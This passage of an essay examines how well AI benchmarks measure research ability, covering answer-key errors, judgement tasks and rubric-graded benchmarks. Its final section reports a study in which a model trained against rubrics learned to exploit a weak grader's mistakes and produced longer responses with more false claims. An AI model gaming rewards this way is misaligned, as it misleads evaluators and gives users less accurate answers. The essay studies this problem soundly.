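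The number of acceptable answers in the key matters too. A search topic in NIST's tests usually has many relevant documents, so a dispute about one of them makes little difference. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) examines MS MARCO, a search benchmark much closer to having a single answer key. For 94% of its 6,980 development questions, only one of the collection's 8.8 million passages is marked as relevant. An assessor looked at ten candidate passages for each question and picked one that contained an answer, but did not have to find the best one.

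The researchers took a search system that ranked only 30th on the leaderboard and compared its top result with the passage in the key. The two differed on 5,112 questions. Paid workers who saw both passages preferred the system's passage on 2,996 of these, or 59%. A system that always returned the passage in the key would get a perfect score, but people would like its results less than the 30th-place system's.

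Arabzadeh and colleagues then collected the top results of leading systems for more than 500 questions, had workers choose the best passage for each question, and scored the systems again. They concluded that the benchmark might no longer detect real improvements. A single-answer key can work well while systems are weak, because finding the stored passage is a good sign that a system can find relevant passages. Once systems regularly find passages better than the stored one, those improvements are scored as errors under the same key.

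Stable rankings also don't help someone who needs to know how capable a model is, rather than which model is ahead. OpenAI uses evaluation results in its decisions about deployment and safety. If a developer plans to add safeguards once a model passes 80% on some test, and faulty items keep every model below 79%, the developer will never add the safeguards, even if the ranking is accurate.

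## What goes unmeasured

Even a test with a flawless answer key may measure only part of the ability it is named for. If a driving test consisted only of written questions about traffic rules, people could pass it without being able to steer. The psychologist Samuel Messick called this fault construct underrepresentation; the construct is the ability the test should measure. He contrasted it with construct-irrelevant variance, which arises when scores depend on something other than that ability, such as a knack for spotting the right option in a multiple-choice question.

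Correcting the answers in HLE or GPQA makes their scores more accurate, but the benchmarks still don't test the research skills that their builders left out because they couldn't write answer keys for them.

### Research skills without an answer key

Single-answer benchmarks don't measure the choice of what to investigate, because the question writer has already made it. Suppose a biologist wants to know why a cancer drug stops working in some patients. The tumour may have mutated, the liver may be breaking the drug down faster, or patients may be skipping doses, and the biologist has to choose which possibility is worth a year's work. The correct choice depends on what other laboratories are doing, what equipment is available and what later turns out to be true, so nobody can write it down beforehand.

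The biologist then has to design a study. Comparing tumour samples from before and after treatment more closely reflects what happens in patients, while growing resistant cells in a dish gives more control. An answer key could list fatal flaws, such as the lack of a comparison group, but not every sound design.

Evidence often conflicts, and a single-answer benchmark doesn't measure how a model weighs it. If two small studies find a mutation in resistant tumours and a larger but less careful one doesn't, the answer key can include a verdict on the mutation. But a model that just counted the studies might reach the same verdict as one that considered their quality, and both would get the same mark.

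A good review of the subject would also report the rival explanations fairly. An answer key could list the three explanations, but a model could name them all and still badly misrepresent the evidence for each. Most single-answer tests would not even give it credit for naming more than one.

Measuring calibration error on settled questions partly tests whether a model's stated confidence is accurate, but a contested question has no known outcome to compare with that confidence.

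### Whether scores on keyed items predict the other skills

The case against relying on answer-key scores can be put as an argument:

1. Research requires the skills above.
2. Success on items with an answer key doesn't guarantee that a model has them.
3. The tests contain only items with an answer key.
4. So the scores say little about those skills.

The third premise is true of GPQA and HLE, but not of newer benchmarks with rubrics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes most benchmarks as collections of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify.

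The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. If models that do well on keyed items also tend to be good at choosing questions, the scores would be evidence of that skill, but not proof of it, even though the test doesn't measure it directly.

There is some reason to expect this, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values so that

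expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the real scores. This would work badly if models that were good at coding were often bad at science.

The index can only show that the skills its benchmarks test go together, and those benchmarks seem to test mostly checkable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which uses the index and three other measures, warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Epoch AI's researchers would also like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. So using the index to predict performance on work without an answer key assumes much of what we want to find out.

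Even a strong correlation would not show how good the models are at the unmeasured skills. Suppose four successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on single-answer questions, and experts think 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of their research proposals are worth pursuing. The correlation is perfect, but four out of five of the last model's proposals are still not worth pursuing. Models have improved at so many things since 2023 that strong correlations of this kind are easy to find. Testing the unmeasured skills directly is more informative.

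### METR's checkable tasks and judgement tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's original results showed that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work for METR, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

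Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

The same summary rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would run. If so, models have improved at this kind of judgement but still aren't good at it.

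A count of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs by human outsiders the same staff would have found useful. Its meaning also depends on the number of attempts. With a true success rate of 10%, a hypothetical set of 30 designs would still include no useful ones about 4% of the time.

The philosophical task appears to use the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which comes from Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. As *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains, the dataset contains 287 positions and 763 critiques written by people. A reference human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, such as its clarity, its correctness and how central a point it attacks. A model reads the position and the critique, gives its own seven scores, and gets a penalty for differing from the human:

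penalty = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

Here |Δ| is the size of the difference between the two raters' scores. If the human gave clarity less than 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight. For example, suppose a model gives a critique 0.8 overall where the human gave 0.6, puts centrality × strength at 0.72 where the human put it at 0.40, and rates correctness 0.1 higher than the human did. If the other scores match, the penalty is 0.100 + 0.064 + 0.010 = 0.174.

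This test of judgement uses an answer key that records a reference rater's opinion. It gives partial credit for close answers, which is an improvement on right-or-wrong marking. But a model could get a worse penalty than a human either because it judges arguments badly or because its judgements are defensible but differ from the reference rater's, and the total penalty doesn't distinguish between these causes.

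METR found a similar contrast in an earlier test that did not have this problem. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This observation comes from only one task, but it concerns the kind of decision that is usually already made in a benchmark question.

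Without a common scale, it is difficult to say how far judgement lags behind. Even for checkable tasks, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

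Models also perform worse on real work inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with data on research tasks at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Poor judgement may not explain the whole gap. A model may also fail at an employee's task because the instructions are vague or because it lacks background that everyone in the office has, and some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

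### Designing studies and choosing questions in political science

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested two research skills using the same set of proposals. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares models with James Snyder, a leading political economist who was Hall's advisor. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good research. Fifteen attempts per model produced over 260 usable proposals.

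The graders were AI models and PhD candidates in American politics. They saw pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the design that would answer its own question more convincingly. They also chose the proposal that would teach them more about an important question or mechanism, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

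GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the frontier models the two companies released from January 2026 onwards did better than Snyder on design. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, even though such states usually differ in other ways. Newer models looked for natural experiments, where circumstances happen to separate otherwise similar groups. The graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

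This is good evidence that a model can improve greatly at one skill that has no answer key while lagging in another. The comparison with Snyder is less secure, because the choice of papers may have exaggerated both results. The models had an advantage on design because some of the papers are decades old and predate today's standard methods, and because Snyder had to carry out the designs with real data while the models only had to propose theirs. But Hall and Myers used highly cited papers, whose questions other researchers had already found worth pursuing, and this helped Snyder on questions.

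The human graders also showed no consistent agreement about the quality of the questions. That doesn't necessarily invalidate the result. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the pairs, exactly the rate expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be 0 even though both prefer Snyder's questions overall. But their judgments of individual questions would be almost useless for training a model.

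Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in politics is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a human came up with it. They also mention an analysis of AI research in which P-Zero contends that AI's taste in experiments now exceeds a human expert baseline. They consider AI research a much cleaner field than politics, so both findings could be right.

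### The two tracks of FrontierScience

On FrontierScience, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the short-answer olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems, which are graded with rubrics. The public set has only 60 research problems, so a different selection could easily have moved the 25% by about 11 points, but that is far too little to explain the 52-point gap.

But the research problems may be harder. Wang and colleagues intended each one to take at least three to five hours, and they didn't test how well humans do on either set. If specialists solved 90% of the olympiad problems and 35% of the research problems, the gap between the models' scores on the two sets would look ordinary.

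The two sets also went through different filters. An olympiad question needed changing if one of OpenAI's internal models answered it correctly. The team discarded or heavily modified a research problem if a model scored highly on the rubric. Scores on each set depend partly on how strict its filter was, and the filters probably made both sets harder for OpenAI's models than for others.

The pass mark also affects scores, because a response to a research problem counts as a success only if it earns at least 7 of the 10 rubric points. Suppose each rubric had ten one-point criteria, and a model met each one independently with probability 0.54. It would earn 54% of the points on average but reach 7 or more only 25% of the time, so its score would be about 25%.

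Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason raised its score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the olympiad problems and from 18% to 25% on the research problems, so the two sets seem to draw on some of the same abilities. The research set leaves out much of what the argument above is about. Many of its points are for specific facts or equations, and Wang and colleagues say it tests reasoning within a given problem more than coming up with ideas.

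### High scores for scientific judgement on LifeSciBench

The results of LifeSciBench seem to point the other way. The best model, the specialised GPT-Rosalind, earned 0.576 of the available rubric points on average. It scored much higher on translation (0.712), which means connecting laboratory findings to patients and clinical trials, and on scientific communication (0.718), though Liu and colleagues warn that the communication category is small.

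Every model was among its weakest on criteria that required a correct sequence or structure, such as a stretch of DNA or a chemical formula. GPT-Rosalind met 46.9% of these criteria and Grok 4.3 met 18.0%. Such outputs are much easier to check than advice about a clinical trial, so how well models do doesn't simply depend on whether a task has an answer key.

The scores may partly reflect how strict the criteria are. One wrong letter can make a DNA sequence useless, whereas a paragraph about safety risks can omit something and still earn most of its points. In one sample task from the analysis category, the instruction is to name the one or two most promising targets for cancer treatment, but the rubric gives 3 points for naming each of five possible targets. A response that lists all five therefore scores better on that part than one that follows the instruction. If rubrics for translation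 tasks work similarly, a high score might reflect thoroughness more than judgement.

Lenient rubrics don't easily explain the differences between models, though, because the same criteria apply to every model. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by 0.086 on explaining mechanisms, 0.079 on designing experiments and 0.078 on critique and validation, but by only 0.001 on generating exact constructs. The larger gains could have come from longer answers that mention more things, but some real improvement in scientific reasoning seems at least as likely.

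Many tasks also require a model to extract information from attached files, which is a separate source of difficulty. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, but only 28.1% of those with attachments or links. If exact-output tasks come with files more often, some of their difficulty comes from the files rather than from the need for an exact answer.

Most plausibly, models are fairly good at structured scientific judgement when they are given the question and the evidence. This is evidence against the claim that keyed scores give no information about judgement, but it is weaker evidence about contested questions because of LifeSciBench's 90% agreement rule.

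### How training on checkable rewards may widen the gap

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade a model's attempts immediately. If a specialist needs half an hour to judge a research proposal, grading 10,000 proposals takes 5,000 hours. Finding out whether a proposal was a good idea may take years.

Expert verdicts are also less consistent. Suppose half of a model's attempts are good and a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability e. The average difference in reward between good and bad attempts then shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, and training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many attempts for an equally clear signal. That is 1.6 times as many if the grader is wrong 10% of the time, and 25 times at 40%. Systematic errors are worse, because a model trained by graders who like long proposals learns to write long proposals.

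Developers have good reason to train more on checkable tasks, which could make scores on single-answer benchmarks rise faster than models' judgement improves. A benchmark that once gave a fair idea of a model's general ability would then overstate it, even if nobody trained on the benchmark itself.

The size of this effect is unclear. Skills learned from training on checkable tasks may carry over to other work, and developers can also have a model assign rewards using a rubric. The sharp improvement in study design on SnyderBench suggests that at least one of these is happening. The weak results for exact sequences on LifeSciBench also show that a task can be easy to check and still hard for models.

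*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's records of AI agents' attempts at tasks to look for what makes the agents so much stronger at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of the explanations it tested. This is only weak evidence against a role for checkable rewards, because the post attributes the null result mostly to limits of the data and the method, and because nearly all of METR's time-horizon tasks can be checked.

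### Judging when AI can automate research

Whether it matters that benchmarks don't measure judgement depends on whether people still make the judgements. Suppose 60% of the time on a project goes to checkable work such as writing code, and 40% to judgement. If AI does the checkable work ten times as fast, the whole project runs about 1/(0.4 + 0.06) = 2.2 times as fast. Doing that work a hundred times as fast raises the figure only to 2.5. AI can therefore speed up research considerably while people make the judgements, but it can't replace them until it can make the judgements well.

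METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up research there. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3) and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the idea that judgement is already holding research back, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

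Part of this progress was measured on Epoch AI's index. The index is a reasonable way to measure how quickly new models improve at its tasks, since for that purpose it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems made the research decisions behind the models. It is much less useful for judging whether AI could have made those decisions alone.

When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, but it also interviewed an Anthropic employee and ran Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) included the philosophical-argument dataset again when it assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic.

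Safety research may be harder to automate than research that makes models more capable. Researchers can time a new training method to see if it is faster, and METR has a task of this kind, in which models compete to train a small language model efficiently. It is much harder to check whether a new evaluation would expose a deceptive model, or whether an argument that a system is safe contains a subtle mistake. METR's two judgement tasks are fairly close to this work. If models keep lagging on such tasks, AI could greatly speed up capabilities research before anyone could trust it to do safety research, and benchmarks made up of checkable tasks would give little warning.

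## Grading with rubrics

The research problems in FrontierScience and the tasks in LifeSciBench come with rubrics instead of stored answers, and a grader adds up the points a response earns for meeting the criteria. Rubrics let test builders grade an experimental design or a long report, which no answer key could cover. The wording of the criteria determines whether a rubric also accepts several defensible answers.

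### Writing and applying a rubric

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for grading AI agents that search the web and write long reports. One expert drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed the draft until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent check. The experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering but weren't specialists in every topic. Building the benchmark took over 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours per prompt.

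The authors give each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes an error. A language model then marks the criterion as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). If criterion i has weight wᵢ and mark mᵢ, then

score = (sum of wᵢmᵢ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an error worth −4. If a response satisfies the first criterion, partly satisfies the second and contains the error, it scores (5 + 1.5 − 4) / 10 = 25%.

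Small changes in a rubric's wording affect the grading. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, model graders agreed slightly better with human ones. When they had a language model expand the criteria instead, agreement fell by 15 to 20 points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which rubrics that a model had written without much checking cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric. This is a good reason to pay experts to write rubrics, despite the cost.

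### Four benchmarks compared

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how models respond in conversations about health. The table compares it with three benchmarks that are closer to research.

| | HealthBench | FrontierScience Research | ResearchRubrics | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 conversations | 60 public problems | 101 prompts | 750 tasks |
| Rubric writers | 262 physicians | 45 scientists | Experts with a STEM background | 173 scientists with PhDs |
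| Criteria | 48,562 | 10 points per problem | 2,593 | 19,020 |
| Points per criterion | −10 to +10 | Often 1, sometimes with a half point for a partial answer | −5 to +5 | Varies by task |
| Pass mark | None | 7 of 10 points | None | 70% of points |

The HealthBench counts come from *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench's grader gives a yes or no for each criterion, and a response with enough errors can score below zero. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were penalties for something a response should avoid.

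*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for assigning points by hand without explaining why one element matters more than another. Different rubrics may then apply different standards. ResearchRubrics partly deals with this by tying its weights to a six-level scale, from "critically detrimental" to "critically important".

LifeSciBench had the most elaborate review. Each accepted task went through an average of six automated review cycles and at least two rounds of expert review. Reviewers checked the facts and whether the question asked for what the rubric rewarded. Another 453 experts then rated the finished tasks, and Liu and colleagues report that over 96% agreed the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful.

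The best score in the ResearchRubrics paper is 67.7%, from Gemini Deep Research in November 2025. That score and GPT-Rosalind's 57.6% on LifeSciBench are average shares of points earned, while GPT-5.2's 25% on FrontierScience Research is the share of attempts that passed. GPT-Rosalind's pass rate on LifeSciBench is 36.1%. All these results are older than the leading models of autumn 2026, which would probably do better.

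A pass mark can hide partial progress. On 109 LifeSciBench tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time but still earned at least half the points. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) says that in such cases a model may have found the relevant evidence but missed a key constraint or miscalculated.

Without a pass mark, a response can make up for a serious omission with minor points. ResearchRubrics calls a criterion "mandatory" if its weight is 4 or 5, positive or negative, but scores it like any other, so two optional criteria worth 3 points each outweigh a mandatory one worth 5. Other benchmarks are stricter. ClinConsensus gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, and *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets the score to zero after any safety-critical error. A rule like that works well if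 experts agree on which errors are serious, but it could be very unfair to a response that takes a defensible minority view.

### A cancer rubric worked through

Liu and colleagues print the full rubric for the cancer task that gives points for naming five targets. The model gets data on gene activity at many spots across a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to group the spots into four clusters, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies, which are treatments aimed at a particular protein on the cancer cells. It should choose them by comparing how common each protein is in tumour and non-tumour regions.

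| What earns points | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct analysis of the four clusters, including the lack of an immune cluster | 30 |
| Naming the protein F3 as a possible target (3) and giving four figures about it (6) | 9 |
| Naming TROP2, HER2, NECTIN4 and HER3 as possible targets, 3 points each | 12 |
| Choosing NECTIN4 for this patient (5) and suggesting its drug with a caveat (6) | 11 |
| Choosing HER3 for this patient (5) and suggesting its drug (6) | 11 |
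| Noting that some immune-based drugs may work poorly here | 3 |
| **Total** | **76** |

A response needs 54 points to reach 70%. Suppose five responses get the cluster analysis right and include the immune caveat, which gives each 33 points. They differ only in what they say about targets.

| Response | Points | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the NECTIN4 drug only | 47 | 62% | Fail |
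| Recommends the NECTIN4 and HER3 drugs | 61 | 80% | Pass |
| Recommends drugs against TROP2 and HER2 | 39 | 51% | Fail |
| Recommends a drug against F3, with its figures | 42 | 55% | Fail |
| Recommends drugs against TROP2 and HER2, but also lists the other three targets and F3's figures | 54 | 71% | Pass |

The first response follows the instruction to recommend one or two therapies and picks one the author favours, but fails. The last response recommends neither of the author's choices, but passes because it mentions everything else on the list.

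The prompt also asks for figures on the recommended targets, but the rubric includes figures only for F3, a target it doesn't reward recommending. A response that correctly reports the figures for NECTIN4 gets no credit for them. The reviewers were supposed to catch mismatches like this.

The F3 response shows how experts could disagree. F3 appears in over 90% of the tumour spots, and its odds ratio of 11 to 13 makes it look like a good target. But it also appears in 80–90% of the other spots, so its specificity (the share of non-tumour spots without it) is only 12–16%. The author presumably gave more weight to specificity. A cancer specialist might reasonably prefer F3 because US regulators have already approved a drug against it, tisotumab vedotin, for cervical cancer.

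The TROP2 and HER2 response may deserve its low score, because the patient's data could clearly favour NECTIN4 and HER3. The rubric doesn't include the figures needed to check this. This task is also only one of 750, although Liu and colleagues chose it to illustrate the benchmark.

Unlike an answer key, this rubric gives credit for a correct cluster analysis even if the final recommendation is wrong, and for the caveat about immune-based drugs. But when the score is the sum of points for each criterion, the safest way to score well is to cover everything the rubric's author listed, and a valid answer that the author didn't foresee earns little.

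The same problem appears in *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model generated questions and rubrics from survey articles in 75 fields. Some of the criteria require the response to cite one particular paper. The best system tested fully met fewer than 11% of the citation criteria. Some of those failures must be real gaps, but a response also fails if it supports the same point with a different, equally good paper.

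### Criteria that allow for several answers

The simplest solution is to accept any one of several answers. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how well language models, acting as tutors, respond to students with challenging behaviour. Each rubric lists several evidence-based approaches, and a response succeeds if it meets at least one criterion. *TutorCaseBench* explains that requiring a response to meet several criteria could favour broad, abstract advice over one approach applied clearly. If the cancer task also required only one criterion, NECTIN4 alone would count as a complete recommendation.

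**Conditional criteria** apply only if the response makes a certain choice. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading open-text legal answers, proposes separate paths through the rubric for alternative solutions. Graders would also judge later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. For example, if a candidate concludes that a contract is invalid, the grader would check whether the rest of the answer follows from that, even if the rubric's author thought the contract was valid.

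A rubric can also give **credit for a justified choice**, whatever the choice is. In the cancer task, the cluster analysis and immune caveat could keep their 33 points, and the author could divide the other 43 like this:

- 5 points for recommending one or two targets, and no more
- 16 points for correctly reporting the four figures for each recommended target
- 10 points for naming a drug against each target and saying whether it is an established treatment for cervical cancer
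- 12 points for using the figures to explain why the choice is better than at least one alternative
- minus 10 points for recommending a target that is no more common in the tumour than elsewhere

The first four responses could then all earn full marks if they were well argued. But the author would need to calculate figures for every plausible target, and the grader would have to judge how good an explanation is, which is much harder than checking whether the response mentions NECTIN4.

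Penalties can lower the scores of bad answers without favouring one good answer. For example, a rubric on what *Stegosaurus* plates were for could subtract points for claiming that the evidence has settled the question, but still let the model argue for temperature control, defence or recognition.

Researchers disagree about how practical this is. Chen and colleagues discuss a method that counts a response's errors instead of its correct points, on the grounds that errors are often easier to list than good answers when many answers are valid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because a rubric author can list the facts that should appear but not all the ways a response could be misleading or subtly false. Both claims can be true, since a grader only has to find the errors in the response it is given, while a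 rubric author has to predict the errors in every response.

Some aspects of quality may be hard to capture in any list of criteria. Chen and colleagues cite a study of expert legal tasks in which rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the true quality ranking, compared with 0.91 when judges compared pairs of responses. The gap is large, but it comes from one benchmark in one field.

Criteria like these matter most on contested questions, which builders of rubric benchmarks often filter out. LifeSciBench does this with its 90% agreement rule. Yifei and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how much appropriate answers to each question would vary, and dropped every question rated above 4.

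### Faulty rubrics

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for faults in three medical benchmarks. Their main one was HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. They used an existing list of eight types of fault:

| Fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Subjective | The criterion uses a word such as "good" without saying what counts |
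| Non-atomic | It bundles several requirements that a grader could score separately |
| Ungrounded | It asks the grader to check a fact without supplying a source or limits |
| Misaligned or rigid | It rewards the wrong thing, or is stricter than the prompt |
| Missing criteria | The rubric leaves out something that the prompt calls for |
| Hackable | A response can score well through length or keywords without being better |
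| Low signal | Good and bad responses get nearly the same score |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward or punish the same thing |

FrontierScience seems to have a rigid criterion in one of its sample physics problems. The prompt says that the solver "need only consider" the first two terms of an infinite sum, but the rubric gives a point for using only two. If the rubric is read literally, a more thorough solution that uses additional terms loses that point.

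Bad weights can also ruin a rubric whose individual criteria are fine. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. A bad rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, a reported error figure and clear headings, but only 1 for the correct recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation could score 15 of 16 points (94%). In the better version, the recommendation and the reason for it are worth 5 of 9 points, so a memo that gets them wrong scores at most 44%.

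Dixit and Hosseini used five language models to find faults in HealthBench Professional. A majority of the five flagged 56% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, 21% as ungrounded, 16% as subjective and 11% as non-atomic. They also found something missing from the rubrics for 89% of the conversations. These rates are very uncertain because the models hardly agreed on which criteria were faulty (Cohen's kappa averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault) and no human experts checked their verdicts. One model called 1.6% of the rubrics hackable and another 42%.

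The evidence on bundled criteria is better, because Dixit and Hosseini tested the effect of splitting them. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three symptoms. After the split, each symptom is worth 2 points, so a response that mentions only one drops from 6 points to 2. If the original criterion required all three, a response that mentions two rises from 0 points to 4. For penalties, the score changes in the opposite direction.

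The researchers then had the same model regrade the same responses. On the HealthBench Professional conversations with bundled criteria, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, depending on the responses and the grader. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 19 points in the affected conversations. These opposite effects are good evidence that the rubric's structure caused the changes, because a stricter grader would have lowered scores in both cases.

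Across the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out. Splitting all the bundles lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking. On MentalHealthBench, where over half of the "at least one of" bundles are penalties, most scores rose slightly. On LiveMedBench, the third benchmark, scores changed by less than a point. Bundling therefore seems to affect absolute scores more than rankings, much like the errors in HLE's answer key.

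Dixit and Hosseini recommend that rubric writers list bundled requirements as separate items. This is reasonable for many "all of" criteria, but it would be a mistake where "at least one of" is meant to accept alternative answers. Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for recommending either of two good drugs. If this is split into two 3-point items, a doctor who sensibly chooses one drug gets half marks, while a doctor who hedges by naming both gets full marks. Dixit and Hosseini accept that a rubric writer may have intended "at least one of", and they leave clinicians to judge which scoring is better.

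### Whether longer answers score higher

If a rubric mostly rewards mentioning things, a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* lists freedom from such "verbosity effects" as an advantage of grading against a fixed numerical answer.

Longer reports scored somewhat higher on ResearchRubrics, with a correlation between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents. Sharma and colleagues think this is mostly because longer reports contain more useful information, but they note that testing this would require varying length while keeping the content the same.

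*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of length from the effect of meeting more criteria. Within each question, all six model judges gave longer answers higher scores, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But the answers came from two groups of writers, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520, and the groups' average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The judges seem to have rewarded answers for meeting more criteria, and not for extra words alone. This is fairly good evidence against a simple length bias, although these answers were only a few sentences long. Padding may work differently in a 5,000-word report, where a writer can add many loosely relevant facts in the hope that some are in the rubric.

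HealthBench Professional penalizes length directly. According to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical AI system built to do well on it, the benchmark subtracts 0.0000294 from the score for each character beyond 2,000. The deduction for an extra 1,000 characters is about 2.9 percentage points, so the added text raises the score only if it gains more than that on the rubric.

MDIA's developers optimised for this rule by telling their system to cut filler but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. This shortened its average response from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The penalty for responses of those lengths falls from 7.0 to 2.3 points. The shorter responses may well be better for a busy doctor. But the developers chose the target length by looking at benchmark scores, so the improvement is weaker evidence of better medical reasoning than the same gain from a system not tuned to the rule.

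### Training models against rubrics

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model over thousands of attempts to produce whatever earns points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way on medical and science questions. One grader awarded points during training, and three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

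With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the model learned to exploit grading mistakes. Among the criteria that the grader newly marked as met at each stage of training, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often marked a criterion as met when the response contained only one of two required things, or gave credit for something the response merely implied.

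A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical responses on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

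Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were partly to blame. About 90% of the points were for including something, and under 9% were for being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its results on the correctness and avoidance criteria fell slightly. Its responses grew longer and contained more false claims.

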